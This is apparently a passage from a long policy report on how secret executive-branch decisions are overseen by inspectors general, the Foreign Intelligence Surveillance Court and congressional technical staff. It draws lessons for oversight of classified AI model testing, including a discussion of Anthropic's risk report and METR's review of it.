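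The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their departments. Starting in 2010, the FBI's lawyers told the Justice Department's inspector general that "all" did not include material protected by other laws. They began reviewing documents before handing them over, which slowed the inspector general's work.

The Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed with the FBI in July 2015. It said other laws might allow the Justice Department to withhold grand jury evidence, wiretap records and credit reports. Inspectors could see this material for some purposes, but the department's lawyers would decide whether a purpose qualified. The FBI had listed ten more types of information it might restrict, according to The Intercept. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, told senators that he had just received redacted records for a review of how the FBI used its power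 to collect telephone data in bulk.

The Office of Legal Counsel's argument was reasonable, because Congress had passed strict rules on grand jury secrecy and courts do not assume that a general phrase in one law overrides a specific ban in another. But the office's interpretation let the department under investigation decide what its investigator could read.

Congress rejected that interpretation in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016, which gave inspectors their present right of access. Congress took six years to settle the FBI's objection.

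The new wording has not stopped departments from refusing requests. In May 2025 the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, told Congress that the department was withholding documents as sensitive, deliberative or related to litigation. According to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025), the department had also cancelled her office's interviews with staff and insisted that department lawyers attend any future ones. The department said it looked forward to "collaborative engagement".

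CISA, one of the agencies in the federal AI testing scheme, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, where there is a similar dispute. The department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress in a March 2026 letter that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. He said it had revoked or denied his office's access to at least eight databases. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, denied blocking him and said he only needed to provide more details about his requests.

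A month earlier, Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, had accused the department of repeatedly reminding Cuffari that the secretary could stop his investigations. No secretary had ever used that power. She also said the department had demanded a list of all his active work, including criminal investigations.

Even when an inspector has the evidence, classification can limit who sees the findings. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes covert tests of airport security that Cuffari's office carried out. The department classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, including two of Cuffari's staff and three members of Congress. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission. The agency responsible for airport security could not see the report, and the report's recommendations remained unresolved. If officials handled a dangerous AI test result this way,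 they could say Congress knew about it, even though the people able to fix the weakness did not.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that two of six agencies disputed GAO's authority to review access to their systems by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team.

### The removals of January 2025

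An inspector general who fears dismissal may not fully use a right of access. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", according to *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Presidents Obama and Biden had each removed one, though Trump called the dismissals "a very common thing to do".

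He had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the case-specific reasons that the law requires. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked him for both. CBS News reported that they had received no response by the time a court ruled on the dismissals in September.

Eight of the inspectors sued. The administration argued that the law did not make the President wait 30 days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*. Judge Ana Reyes concluded on 24 September 2025 that the removals violated the statute, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and remove them again after 30 days, so losing that month in office was not an irreparable harm that would justify reinstating them. Government Executive (2025) quoted her as calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a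 structural breach".

Reyes postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling may not settle the inspectors' claims, because that case concerned a limit on the President's power to remove an official, whereas the Inspector General Act requires only notice and reasons. In July Reyes told the parties to prepare for motions for summary judgment (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*).

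The notice was meant to give Congress a chance to object before the dismissals took effect, and by then that chance had passed. A court had found a violation, but eighteen months later the inspectors had won no remedy.

Two later removals came soon after the inspector criticised the administration. Trump dismissed Paul Martin of the US Agency for International Development one day after Martin's office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened its controls on humanitarian aid. He replaced Rocque at the Education Department less than two weeks after she complained to Congress about the withheld documents. Other inspectors could reasonably see the timing as a warning, although it does not prove retaliation.

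The offices also have fewer staff and are issuing fewer reports. The nonprofit Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that staff numbers at inspectors' offices in Cabinet departments fell by an average of 19 per cent between December 2024 and May 2026. The largest loss, 31 per cent, was at the Treasury, which helps run the federal AI testing scheme. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, the offices issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than their 2020–24 averages. These counts do not measure the quality or scope of individual reports, and government shutdowns explain some of the delays in publishing them.

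The White House budget office refused to release 2026 funding for the council that trains inspectors general and runs their shared website, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. But Congress rejected many of the cuts Trump sought for agencies in 2026, Government Executive (2026) reported, and on average it has not reduced funding for inspectors general since fiscal year 2024.

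Many of the new inspectors had political ties to Trump, and 11 current and former staff told NOTUS that some of them had promoted the President and his appointees (*From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*). The older system also had weaknesses. In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) raised GAO's finding of significant failures in how the inspectors' council handled complaints against inspectors and their staff.

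### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In February 2026, congressional leaders saw a top-secret complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. An anonymous intelligence employee alleged that she had withheld classified information for political reasons and that her general counsel's office had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. Gabbard's office had taken eight months to refer the complaint to Congress, according to Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*.

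Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said the law required officials to send the complaint within 21 days, which matches the combined time limits for the inspector general and the Director. He believed someone had tried "to bury this whistleblower complaint". Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and said the complaint contained so much classified detail that it needed a long legal and security review.

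The inspectors' views partly support each side. In June 2025 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegation against Gabbard did not appear credible, but she could not assess the one against the general counsel's office. Her successor, Christopher Fox, said he would not have classed the complaint as urgent, but he respected her decision and sent the complaint on. The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees then rejected it. The employee's lawyer said that heavy redactions made it hard for anyone to reach a fair conclusion.

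Even if the allegations were false, the procedure had a conflict of interest, because the complaint had to pass through the office of the person it accused. That office then cited secrecy to explain the delay. The independence of the inspector general's office was already in question. House Oversight Committee Democrats wrote that Gabbard's office had placed a senior adviser there in May 2025, and that the adviser apparently reported to her. They did not show that the adviser had anything to do with the complaint.

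### Senator Grassley's request

In April 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked the same inspector general's office for an inspection report that he considered relevant to an investigation. The office told his staff that its policy was to consult the intelligence committees, which have jurisdiction over it. It said it was "willing to provide" the report as soon as possible, but after ten days he still had neither the report nor a copy of the policy.

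In his letter, Grassley (2025) accused the office of obstructing Congress. He argued that an inspector general had no authority to decide what each committee could investigate, and he cited the 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee. The resolution preserves other committees' access to "the product of the intelligence activities" of any agency when the matter falls within their jurisdiction. The office replied that it could not interpret Senate and House rules. It could also have argued that an inspector's report is not the product of an intelligence activity.

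The exchange is known mainly from Grassley's letter, and ten days is not a long delay. But an agency could use the same argument about jurisdiction to put off questions about AI tests. If the Senate Commerce Committee asked the NSA how it had tested a model that the Commerce Department's testing unit had also examined, the NSA might refer the request to the intelligence committee.

### What helped overseers get the truth

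Some inquiries have obtained the records they needed and changed an agency's behaviour. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which let agents demand telephone and financial records without a judge's approval. Fine reported in 2007 that agents had broken the rules and had sometimes sent letters claiming emergencies that did not exist. The FBI stopped using these emergency letters and created a compliance office. By checking case files, Fine also found that the FBI had understated the number of requests in the regular reports that congressional committees had received for years. The committees had not known of the errors until then.

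An inspector general's findings can still lead to changes in a department that is resisting oversight. In September 2026 Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, began overhauling the controls on who can use its computer systems after Cuffari's office found weaknesses in them, according to *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). The agency had less reason to resist this report because fixing a technical fault does not require a political appointee to admit misconduct.

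Written duties to inform overseers worked best when they specified what had to be delivered and who had to deliver it. Congress got a detailed account of the surveillance programme after it ordered five named inspectors general to report to four committees. The general duty to keep committees "fully and currently informed" had let the White House decide what counted as informing them.

The 21-day limit for complaints and the 30-day notice for removals were both clear, but officials who missed them faced no immediate penalty. A deadline still makes a delay easy to prove. Warner could name the date by which Congress should have received the Gabbard complaint, while Rockefeller could only say that he had not learned enough.

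Access for staff mattered more than the rank of the person briefed. The Senate's inquiry into CIA interrogations depended on staff who spent years reading cables, which no senator could have done alone. They worked on a computer network that the CIA controlled, which allowed the agency to remove documents and search their drives.

Most of the successful challenges also relied on a source that the agency's leaders had not prepared for the overseer. The cables survived the destruction of the tapes, and Yoo's successors could see the surveillance programme for themselves. Journalists exposed the surveillance and the destruction of the tapes before Congress had fully investigated either. A developer keeps its own copy of a confidential AI filing, so an overseer could check the agency's account against that copy. But a developer that benefited from the agency's inaction would have little reason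 to volunteer its copy, and the overseer would need to know that the filing existed to request it.

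## What the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows about deciding in secret

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules in secret on requests for intelligence surveillance, and its judges usually hear only from the government. The court has worked this way since 1979, so its record is good evidence on whether a judge can find an agency's mistakes without an opponent to point them out.

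### How the court works

Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after Senator Church's committee exposed years of surveillance without warrants. To monitor someone, the government must generally show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or other facility to be monitored.

The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* requires the Chief Justice to choose the court's 11 judges from federal district courts in at least seven judicial circuits. They serve for up to seven years and cannot be reappointed. The section's amendment history shows that the court had only seven judges until 2001.

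Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained to Congress how a typical application moves:

1. The Justice Department submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling.
2. One of the court's own lawyers checks it against the statute, often telephones the department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge on duty that week.
3. The judge may be ready to approve it, or may want conditions, more facts or a hearing. Court staff pass this on to the department.
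4. The department files a final version, with or without changes, or drops the request.
5. The judge rules. If there is a hearing, the department's lawyer attends with a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance.

The statute makes these proceedings ex parte, like police requests for search warrants and ordinary wiretaps. A suspect who heard about the request could stop using the phone. But if prosecutors use an ordinary wiretap at trial, the defence can challenge the application for it. Most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it, and courts have almost never let a defendant read the application for it.

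A review court of three judges, also chosen by the Chief Justice, hears the government's appeals when the FISC refuses a request. If the FISC wrongly approves a request, the target does not know to appeal. The review court first sat in 2002, after the FISC approved two applications with restrictions the government disliked, and it ruled for the government. Since 2015 the FISC has also been able to send the review court questions of law.

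In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to FISA, which let agencies target foreigners abroad by requiring American communications companies to hand over their messages. This gave the court a different kind of task, because its judges approved the procedures once a year and left the choice of targets to the agencies. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

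James Robertson, a former FISC judge, criticised this change at a public workshop in July 2013. He thought that the court was suited to approving individual warrants, but that approving whole programmes had turned it into something like an administrative agency. He said a judge deciding such questions needs to hear both sides.

### What the approval figures measure

Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because it rejects so few applications. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a table compiled by the privacy group EPIC, lists about 33,700 applications from 1979 to 2012 and 12 rejections, some of them only partial. It lists no rejections before 2003.

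Walton replied that these figures count only final applications, after the government has changed or withdrawn the ones a judge would not approve. The court began its own count in 2013 and found that, from July to September, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. Walton believed those months were typical but acknowledged that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it.

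Since 2016 the government's yearly reports have included a second set of figures, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which starts from proposed applications. The two methods give very different pictures:

| Year | Applications counted | Number | Modified | Rejected, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Final | 587 | 0 | 0 |
| 1995 | Final | 697 | 0 | 0 |
| 2003 | Final | 1,727 | 79 | 4 |
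| 2007 | Final | 2,371 | 86 | 4 |
| 2012 | Final | 1,789 | 40 | 0 |
| 2017 | Proposed | 1,372 | 353 | 71 |
| 2019 | Proposed | 863 | 224 | 53 |
| 2021 | Proposed | 391 | 97 | 23 |
| 2023 | Proposed | 363 | 78 | 14 |
| 2025 | Proposed | 257 | 82 | 18 |

The Department of Justice (2026) reported the 2025 figures using both the old and newer counting methods. Under the old method, the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight. Under the newer method, it changed or rejected 39 per cent of what the government first proposed.

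A high approval rate is weak evidence that a court is lax. Walton pointed out that judges had refused only five of 13,593 ordinary criminal wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. Officials who know what a judge will accept tend not to ask for more. The number of changes a court requires is also weak evidence of careful review, because a judge can shorten an order or demand another paragraph of explanation without learning that the facts in the application are wrong.

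### What the NSA had not told the judges

Two opinions declassified in 2013 show how long factual errors could go uncorrected. From 2006, the court let the NSA collect bulk records of Americans' phone calls, which showed who had called whom and when. It allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against an "alert list" of phone numbers. The NSA had said the numbers on the list met the court's standard, but only 1,935 of 17,835 did. Walton, the judge handling the case, wrote in March that a critical part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months the NSA generally needed the court's approval for each search.

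The second opinion, by Judge John Bates in October 2011, concerned messages the NSA took directly from internet cables under Section 702. In May of that year, the government had disclosed that the agency was also picking up bundles of messages, many of them unrelated to a target. Bates asked for more information, and the NSA reviewed a sample of about 50,000 transactions by hand. The results implied that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year.

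Bates ruled that the procedures for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Constitution. He also noted that, for the third time in less than three years, the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The NSA tightened its procedures, and he approved them the next month.

In both cases a judge forced an intelligence agency to change a programme it valued. But the cases are poor evidence that judges can detect violations, because the government disclosed both problems itself, after the practices had gone on for years. Walton told the Washington Post in August 2013 that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government gave it and could not investigate violations on its own.

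### A secret meaning for "relevant"

The phone records programme also depended on a questionable reading of the law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The government argued that an entire database of calls was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few calls that mattered. The FISC accepted this argument in May 2006 without issuing an opinion explaining why. By the summer of 2013, 14 judges had approved the programme 34 times.

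The public learned of it that June, when the Guardian published an order to the phone company Verizon, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Judge Claire Eagan of the FISC then wrote a full defence of the legal reasoning, which the court published in September.

The leak also made a lawsuit possible, because it gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the evidence of standing that the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* had lacked. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. A trial judge in the same dispute had sided with the government, so the FISC's reading was not absurd. But the government had collected the records of millions of people under that reading for seven years before anyone argued against it in open court.

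Critics call this kind of ruling secret law, meaning an interpretation of a public statute that binds the government or a company but the public cannot read. Secret law accumulates because judges reasonably try to be consistent. The FISC keeps its lawyers' analyses and its judges' notes so that the judge who hears a renewal can consult them. This helps a judge notice a recurring problem, but it also gives an early, unopposed interpretation more weight each time another judge relies on it.

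Some members of Congress knew about the interpretation. The law requires the government to send the intelligence and judiciary committees opinions that interpret FISA in a significant way. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned publicly that Americans would be shocked to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules kept them from describing the interpretation, and Congress renewed Section 215 that May.

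### Carter Page and the other 29 applications

The programme opinions dealt with complicated technology. The errors in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, were much simpler. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russia, and between October 2016 and June 2017 four different FISC judges approved surveillance of him.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. It had also left out statements from a key source that undercut the allegations against him. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and later pleaded guilty.

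Horowitz found no evidence in documents or testimony that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he was not satisfied with its explanations for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked a sufficient basis.

A judge could not have found these omissions from the applications alone. Horowitz's team interviewed more than 100 witnesses and examined over a million documents, using the access to departmental records that inspectors general have by law.

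The Page case might have been exceptional, since few investigations involve a presidential campaign. Horowitz therefore examined 29 other applications to monitor Americans, from eight FBI field offices. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a "Woods file" with a document to support every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 Horowitz reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the 29 applications. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average.

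His full audit, published in September 2021, found more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures in the 29 applications. The FBI and the Justice Department had told the court about 209 errors, four of which the department considered material. Officials later found support for many of the remaining statements elsewhere in their records. The audit also found that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had approved since 2015.

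These figures do not show that the surveillance was usually unjustified. Many of the errors were small, such as wrong dates, although the department that made them also decided which ones were material. But checking a Woods file shows only whether a document supports a statement. It would not reveal that an agent had left evidence out of the application, which was the most serious problem in the Page case.

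### The repairs of 2015 and 2024

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015. The same law requires the government to review each of the court's significant opinions for declassification and publish as much as it can. The court's presiding judges must also keep a list of at least five people who can serve as an amicus, an outside lawyer or expert who gives the court arguments it would not otherwise hear.

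The court must appoint an amicus when an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds that an appointment is not appropriate. People designated to serve must be eligible for access to classified information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* includes specialists in privacy and surveillance law and technology executives from cybersecurity companies.

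The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, says the panel of amici has improved the court's work in several cases. But it also says the court appoints amici too rarely and that they do not see all the relevant information. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded four appointments in 2022 and none in 2023.

An amicus cannot appeal either. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress might not be able to change that, because an amicus has suffered no injury and so probably lacks standing.

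The 2024 Act made several more changes:

- The court must appoint an amicus for its yearly review of Section 702, unless that would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.
- As far as practicable, that amicus must have expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection.
- An amicus may address only the issues that the court identifies.
- When an application targets an American, a lawyer must give the judge a written analysis of its evidence and weaknesses.
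- The court must keep transcripts of its hearings, and certain congressional leaders may attend or send staff.
- Officials who deliberately mislead the court face suspension without pay or dismissal.

The limit on what an amicus may address could matter most. The Carter Page applications raised no obvious legal question, and a judge who does not suspect an omission cannot ask an amicus to look for it. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, told Congress that the Act had made the court more one-sided by narrowing amici's role and favouring former government staff. The government's defenders could answer that someone who has run a surveillance programme knows its weak points.

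The amicus system has at least let the court hear from someone other than the government in some important cases. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), amici and the government both briefed the court on whether the NSA's new rules for vetting foreign travellers satisfied the Constitution, in a review that led to a September 2024 opinion.

### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

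Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate would not take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Both chambers then agreed to a short extension to 12 June (Congress, 2026). They did not agree on another, so Section 702 lapsed that day along with the rest of its part of FISA.

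The surveillance continued because the FISC had approved the government's procedures in March for a year, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In mid-November, congressional negotiators had still not settled whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

The rules on amici are still in force because they are in a different part of FISA. But the 2024 requirement to appoint an amicus for the yearly review applies only to Section 702, so it will have little use unless Congress restores the programme.

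The public has not been able to read the ruling that allows the surveillance to continue. Before the Senate voted on the last extension, Wyden obtained what Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) described as a guarantee that the government would declassify the FISC's 17 March opinion within 15 days. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested this in a letter, which Wyden read into the Congressional Record (2026). By 22 June the opinion did not appear to be public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the order was still unpublished in early December. Congress had a classified copy, but voters and outside lawyers had to debate the law without knowing the court's latest interpretation.

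Legislators also seem to have had trouble using their new right to attend the court. A bill in the Congressional Record for 29 April would have required the Attorney General to revoke the existing attendance procedures and write new ones that ensured access.

### If AI decisions went to a secret court

In 2013 Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea of a court similar to the FISC to review drone strikes on terrorism suspects. Robertson opposed it, arguing that federal judges exist to settle disputes between parties and should not approve the executive's plans. Congress never created the court.

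An AI version of this court might review an agency's decision to restrict a model after a classified test. Suppose the agency told the judge that the model had broken into 30 of 40 test systems, but left out that its testers had supplied the passwords for 20 of them. The judge could ask good questions about the law and still approve the restriction on false grounds. The judge could also be misled if the agency wanted to clear a dangerous model and described only the tests the model had passed.

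The Page case suggests that such a court would need auditors who could compare the agency's claims with its complete test records, including results the agency omitted. An AI agency could keep files like the Woods file that link each claim to a test log. The 29 audits suggest that staff would neglect these files unless someone regularly inspected them.

Secret law could also develop quickly. If a court ruled in one case that "advanced cyber capabilities", the phrase in Executive Order 14409, covered a model that could find software flaws but not exploit them, later judges would probably follow that ruling. A new developer might learn of the ruling only after building a model it covered. A judge could usually publish the legal interpretation fairly soon while withholding the test results.

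### Developers can answer back

The strongest reason for hearing only the government's side is that a suspect who learns of a wiretap can defeat it. This reason does not apply to most AI cases, because the government cannot restrict a model without telling its developer, which can then argue its case.

Companies have occasionally argued before the FISC. In *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, Walton (2013) wrote that he knew of one that had contested the substance of a government demand. In 2007 Yahoo refused to hand over customers' communications under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. The court ordered written arguments from both sides and ruled for the government in April 2008. The review court agreed.

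Yahoo's experience shows that a secret case can be unequal even when both sides argue it. Its lawyers could not see some of the classified material the government gave the judges, and the company later disclosed that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. A small AI developer might give in sooner. But Yahoo made the government defend its legal theory against a prepared opponent, which nobody had done for the phone records programme. One of Yahoo's lawyers, Marc Zwillinger, joined the court's first group of amici in 2015.

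A developer would have no reason to challenge an agency's mistake that benefited the developer, such as shelving a warning. An amicus could argue for the people the model might harm, but only if the case reached a judge. Surveillance requests reach the FISC because the law generally forbids the surveillance without an order, whereas an agency can decide to do nothing about an AI incident report without a judge's permission.

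## Whether legislators and their staff can judge technical filings

In 2003 Senator Rockefeller told Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the NSA's surveillance programme, giving as one reason that he was not a technician. A legislator who obtained a confidential AI filing might have the same difficulty. The long safety reports that developers publish give a good idea of what such a legislator would have to judge.

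### Reading a safety report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that AI could automate research and development, and so advance technology fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it thought Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to do all that work. The argument takes up five pages, and two pieces of evidence in it are especially useful for seeing what a reader can check:

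- On an internal set of AI research tasks, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.6, below which it could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.
- Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with a probability of more than 50 per cent. It reported that none of them thought so.

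The model had passed the threshold on the research tasks, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit, which tests AI models, found several weaknesses in this argument. Some of them would have been visible to a layperson:

| Question | Answer | Who could work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model stay below the company's threshold? | No, it scored 0.613 against 0.6 | Any careful reader |
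| Did all 16 employees say the model fell short? | No, one never answered the question directly | An auditor with the survey records |
| Did the survey show that the chance was very low? | No, the lowest answer on offer was "<50%" | A numerate reader with the questionnaire |
| Can employees judge this reliably? | METR doubted it | A specialist in testing AI |
| Does the danger begin only with full automation? | METR thought it could begin earlier | A specialist in AI research |

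Anyone can count survey answers without knowing how a model works, but judging whether the employees' answers were reliable is harder. METR was sceptical of them because it had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In one, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by 19 per cent.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests supported the same conclusion, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A careful legislator could therefore have found real faults in the report and drawn the wrong conclusion about the risk.

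METR's review also took more than seven weeks, from receiving the supporting material on 6 March to finishing on 27 April, though its staff presumably did other work as well. Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages, and the company publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the August report to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A committee would have to find out what had changed between the two reports and whether raising the estimate by one step on a verbal scale was enough.

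The August report also described a failure that a layperson could follow. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons, along with the logs that would have recorded suspicious requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor with the system's records could check when the filters were off and who knew. Anthropic had one of its models search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Staff read the 62 that came neither from Anthropic's teams nor from deliberate safety tests, plus 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Only someone who knows both biology and AI could estimate how many dangerous conversations the model missed.

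### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own office for technical questions. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, after a decade of complaints that members depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. George Miller, the chairman of the House science committee, said in 1963 that "we have to take a great deal on faith," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

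Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on OTA's board and appointed its director. A committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member. The board or the director could also start one.

Besides providing OTA with experts, the law required executive agencies to supply the information it asked for and let its board issue subpoenas. OTA could normally publish its studies, but not material that national security law protected. An office like this could have asked the Commerce Department's AI testing unit for its results and hired people to interpret them. It could not have repeated the tests, because the law barred OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities.

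The annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade, and contractors did much of the specialist work. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. *The OTA Legacy*, the agency's own account, distinguishes its deeper technical analysis from the Congressional Research Service's quick answers and GAO's evaluations of existing programmes.

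Both supporters and opponents complained that OTA was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress might already have voted. Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused its staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's missile defence plan and of revealing highly sensitive information. Three outside reviewers chosen by OTA's director defended the missile defence study. An office that assessed AI filings could expect similar accusations whenever its findings hurt a president's policy or a large company.

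Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, including Congress. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time. Congress cut off OTA's funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

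Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by providing money and appointing a board. Members have tried repeatedly:

- In 2001 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, introduced a bill to restore it at $20 million a year. The bill had 87 cosponsors but went nowhere.
- In 2016 the House rejected an amendment worth $2.5 million by 223 votes to 179.
- In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. A Democratic representative, Mark Takano, and a Republican senator, Thom Tillis, introduced nearly identical bills to reform the office, and neither passed.
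- Takano (2024) asked for $6 million again. Thirty-four House Democrats made the same request in May 2025, according to the Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), and Takano's office was planning another bill.

The sums are tiny by federal standards, so cost alone probably does not explain the failures. Some Republicans still associated OTA with liberal policy, and from 2002 Congress was building a substitute inside GAO.

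### What Congress has instead

GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025, including 41 with PhDs, and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. The team is larger than OTA's permanent staff was, but it also audits federal science programmes.

Few of GAO's specialists may know how to test a frontier model. GAO gave microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering as examples of their fields. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists the technology assessments GAO had completed or started since 2019. Eight have AI in the title and cover subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and how companies develop generative AI, but none of the titles is about testing models for dangerous abilities.

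GAO as a whole is shrinking. Brown, its acting head, expected it to have the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff in fiscal year 2027, down from 3,556 in 2025. MeriTalk reported that a 2025 House budget proposal would have forced GAO to cut at least 2,200 people and reversed the growth in its scientific expertise. Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation flat.

The Congressional Research Service, which has had about 600 employees in recent years, answers members' questions on subjects from farm subsidies to surveillance law. It can explain what a safety report means, but it does not audit agencies. Fellowship programmes add a few scientists and engineers to congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed them there since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. Most fellows stay for about a year, and much of that time would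 pass before they received security clearances.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, has proposed making some of this support permanent. Its draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), released in July, would write GAO's science office into law. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended such an adviser in 2019, partly to help committees recruit their own scientists.

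European legislatures kept their technology offices. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both Houses and is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review. PhD students on short placements write many of them. The European Parliament has had a technology assessment panel since 1987. Its members choose the topics, and the Parliament pays outside researchers for most of the larger studies. Both offices are much smaller than OTA was but have lasted much longer, perhaps because short briefings provoke less opposition. Neither has the legal right OTA had to demand information from government departments, so they could explain to a committee what a dangerous-capability test is but could not inspect test results that a government was keeping secret.

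### The staff who would do the reading

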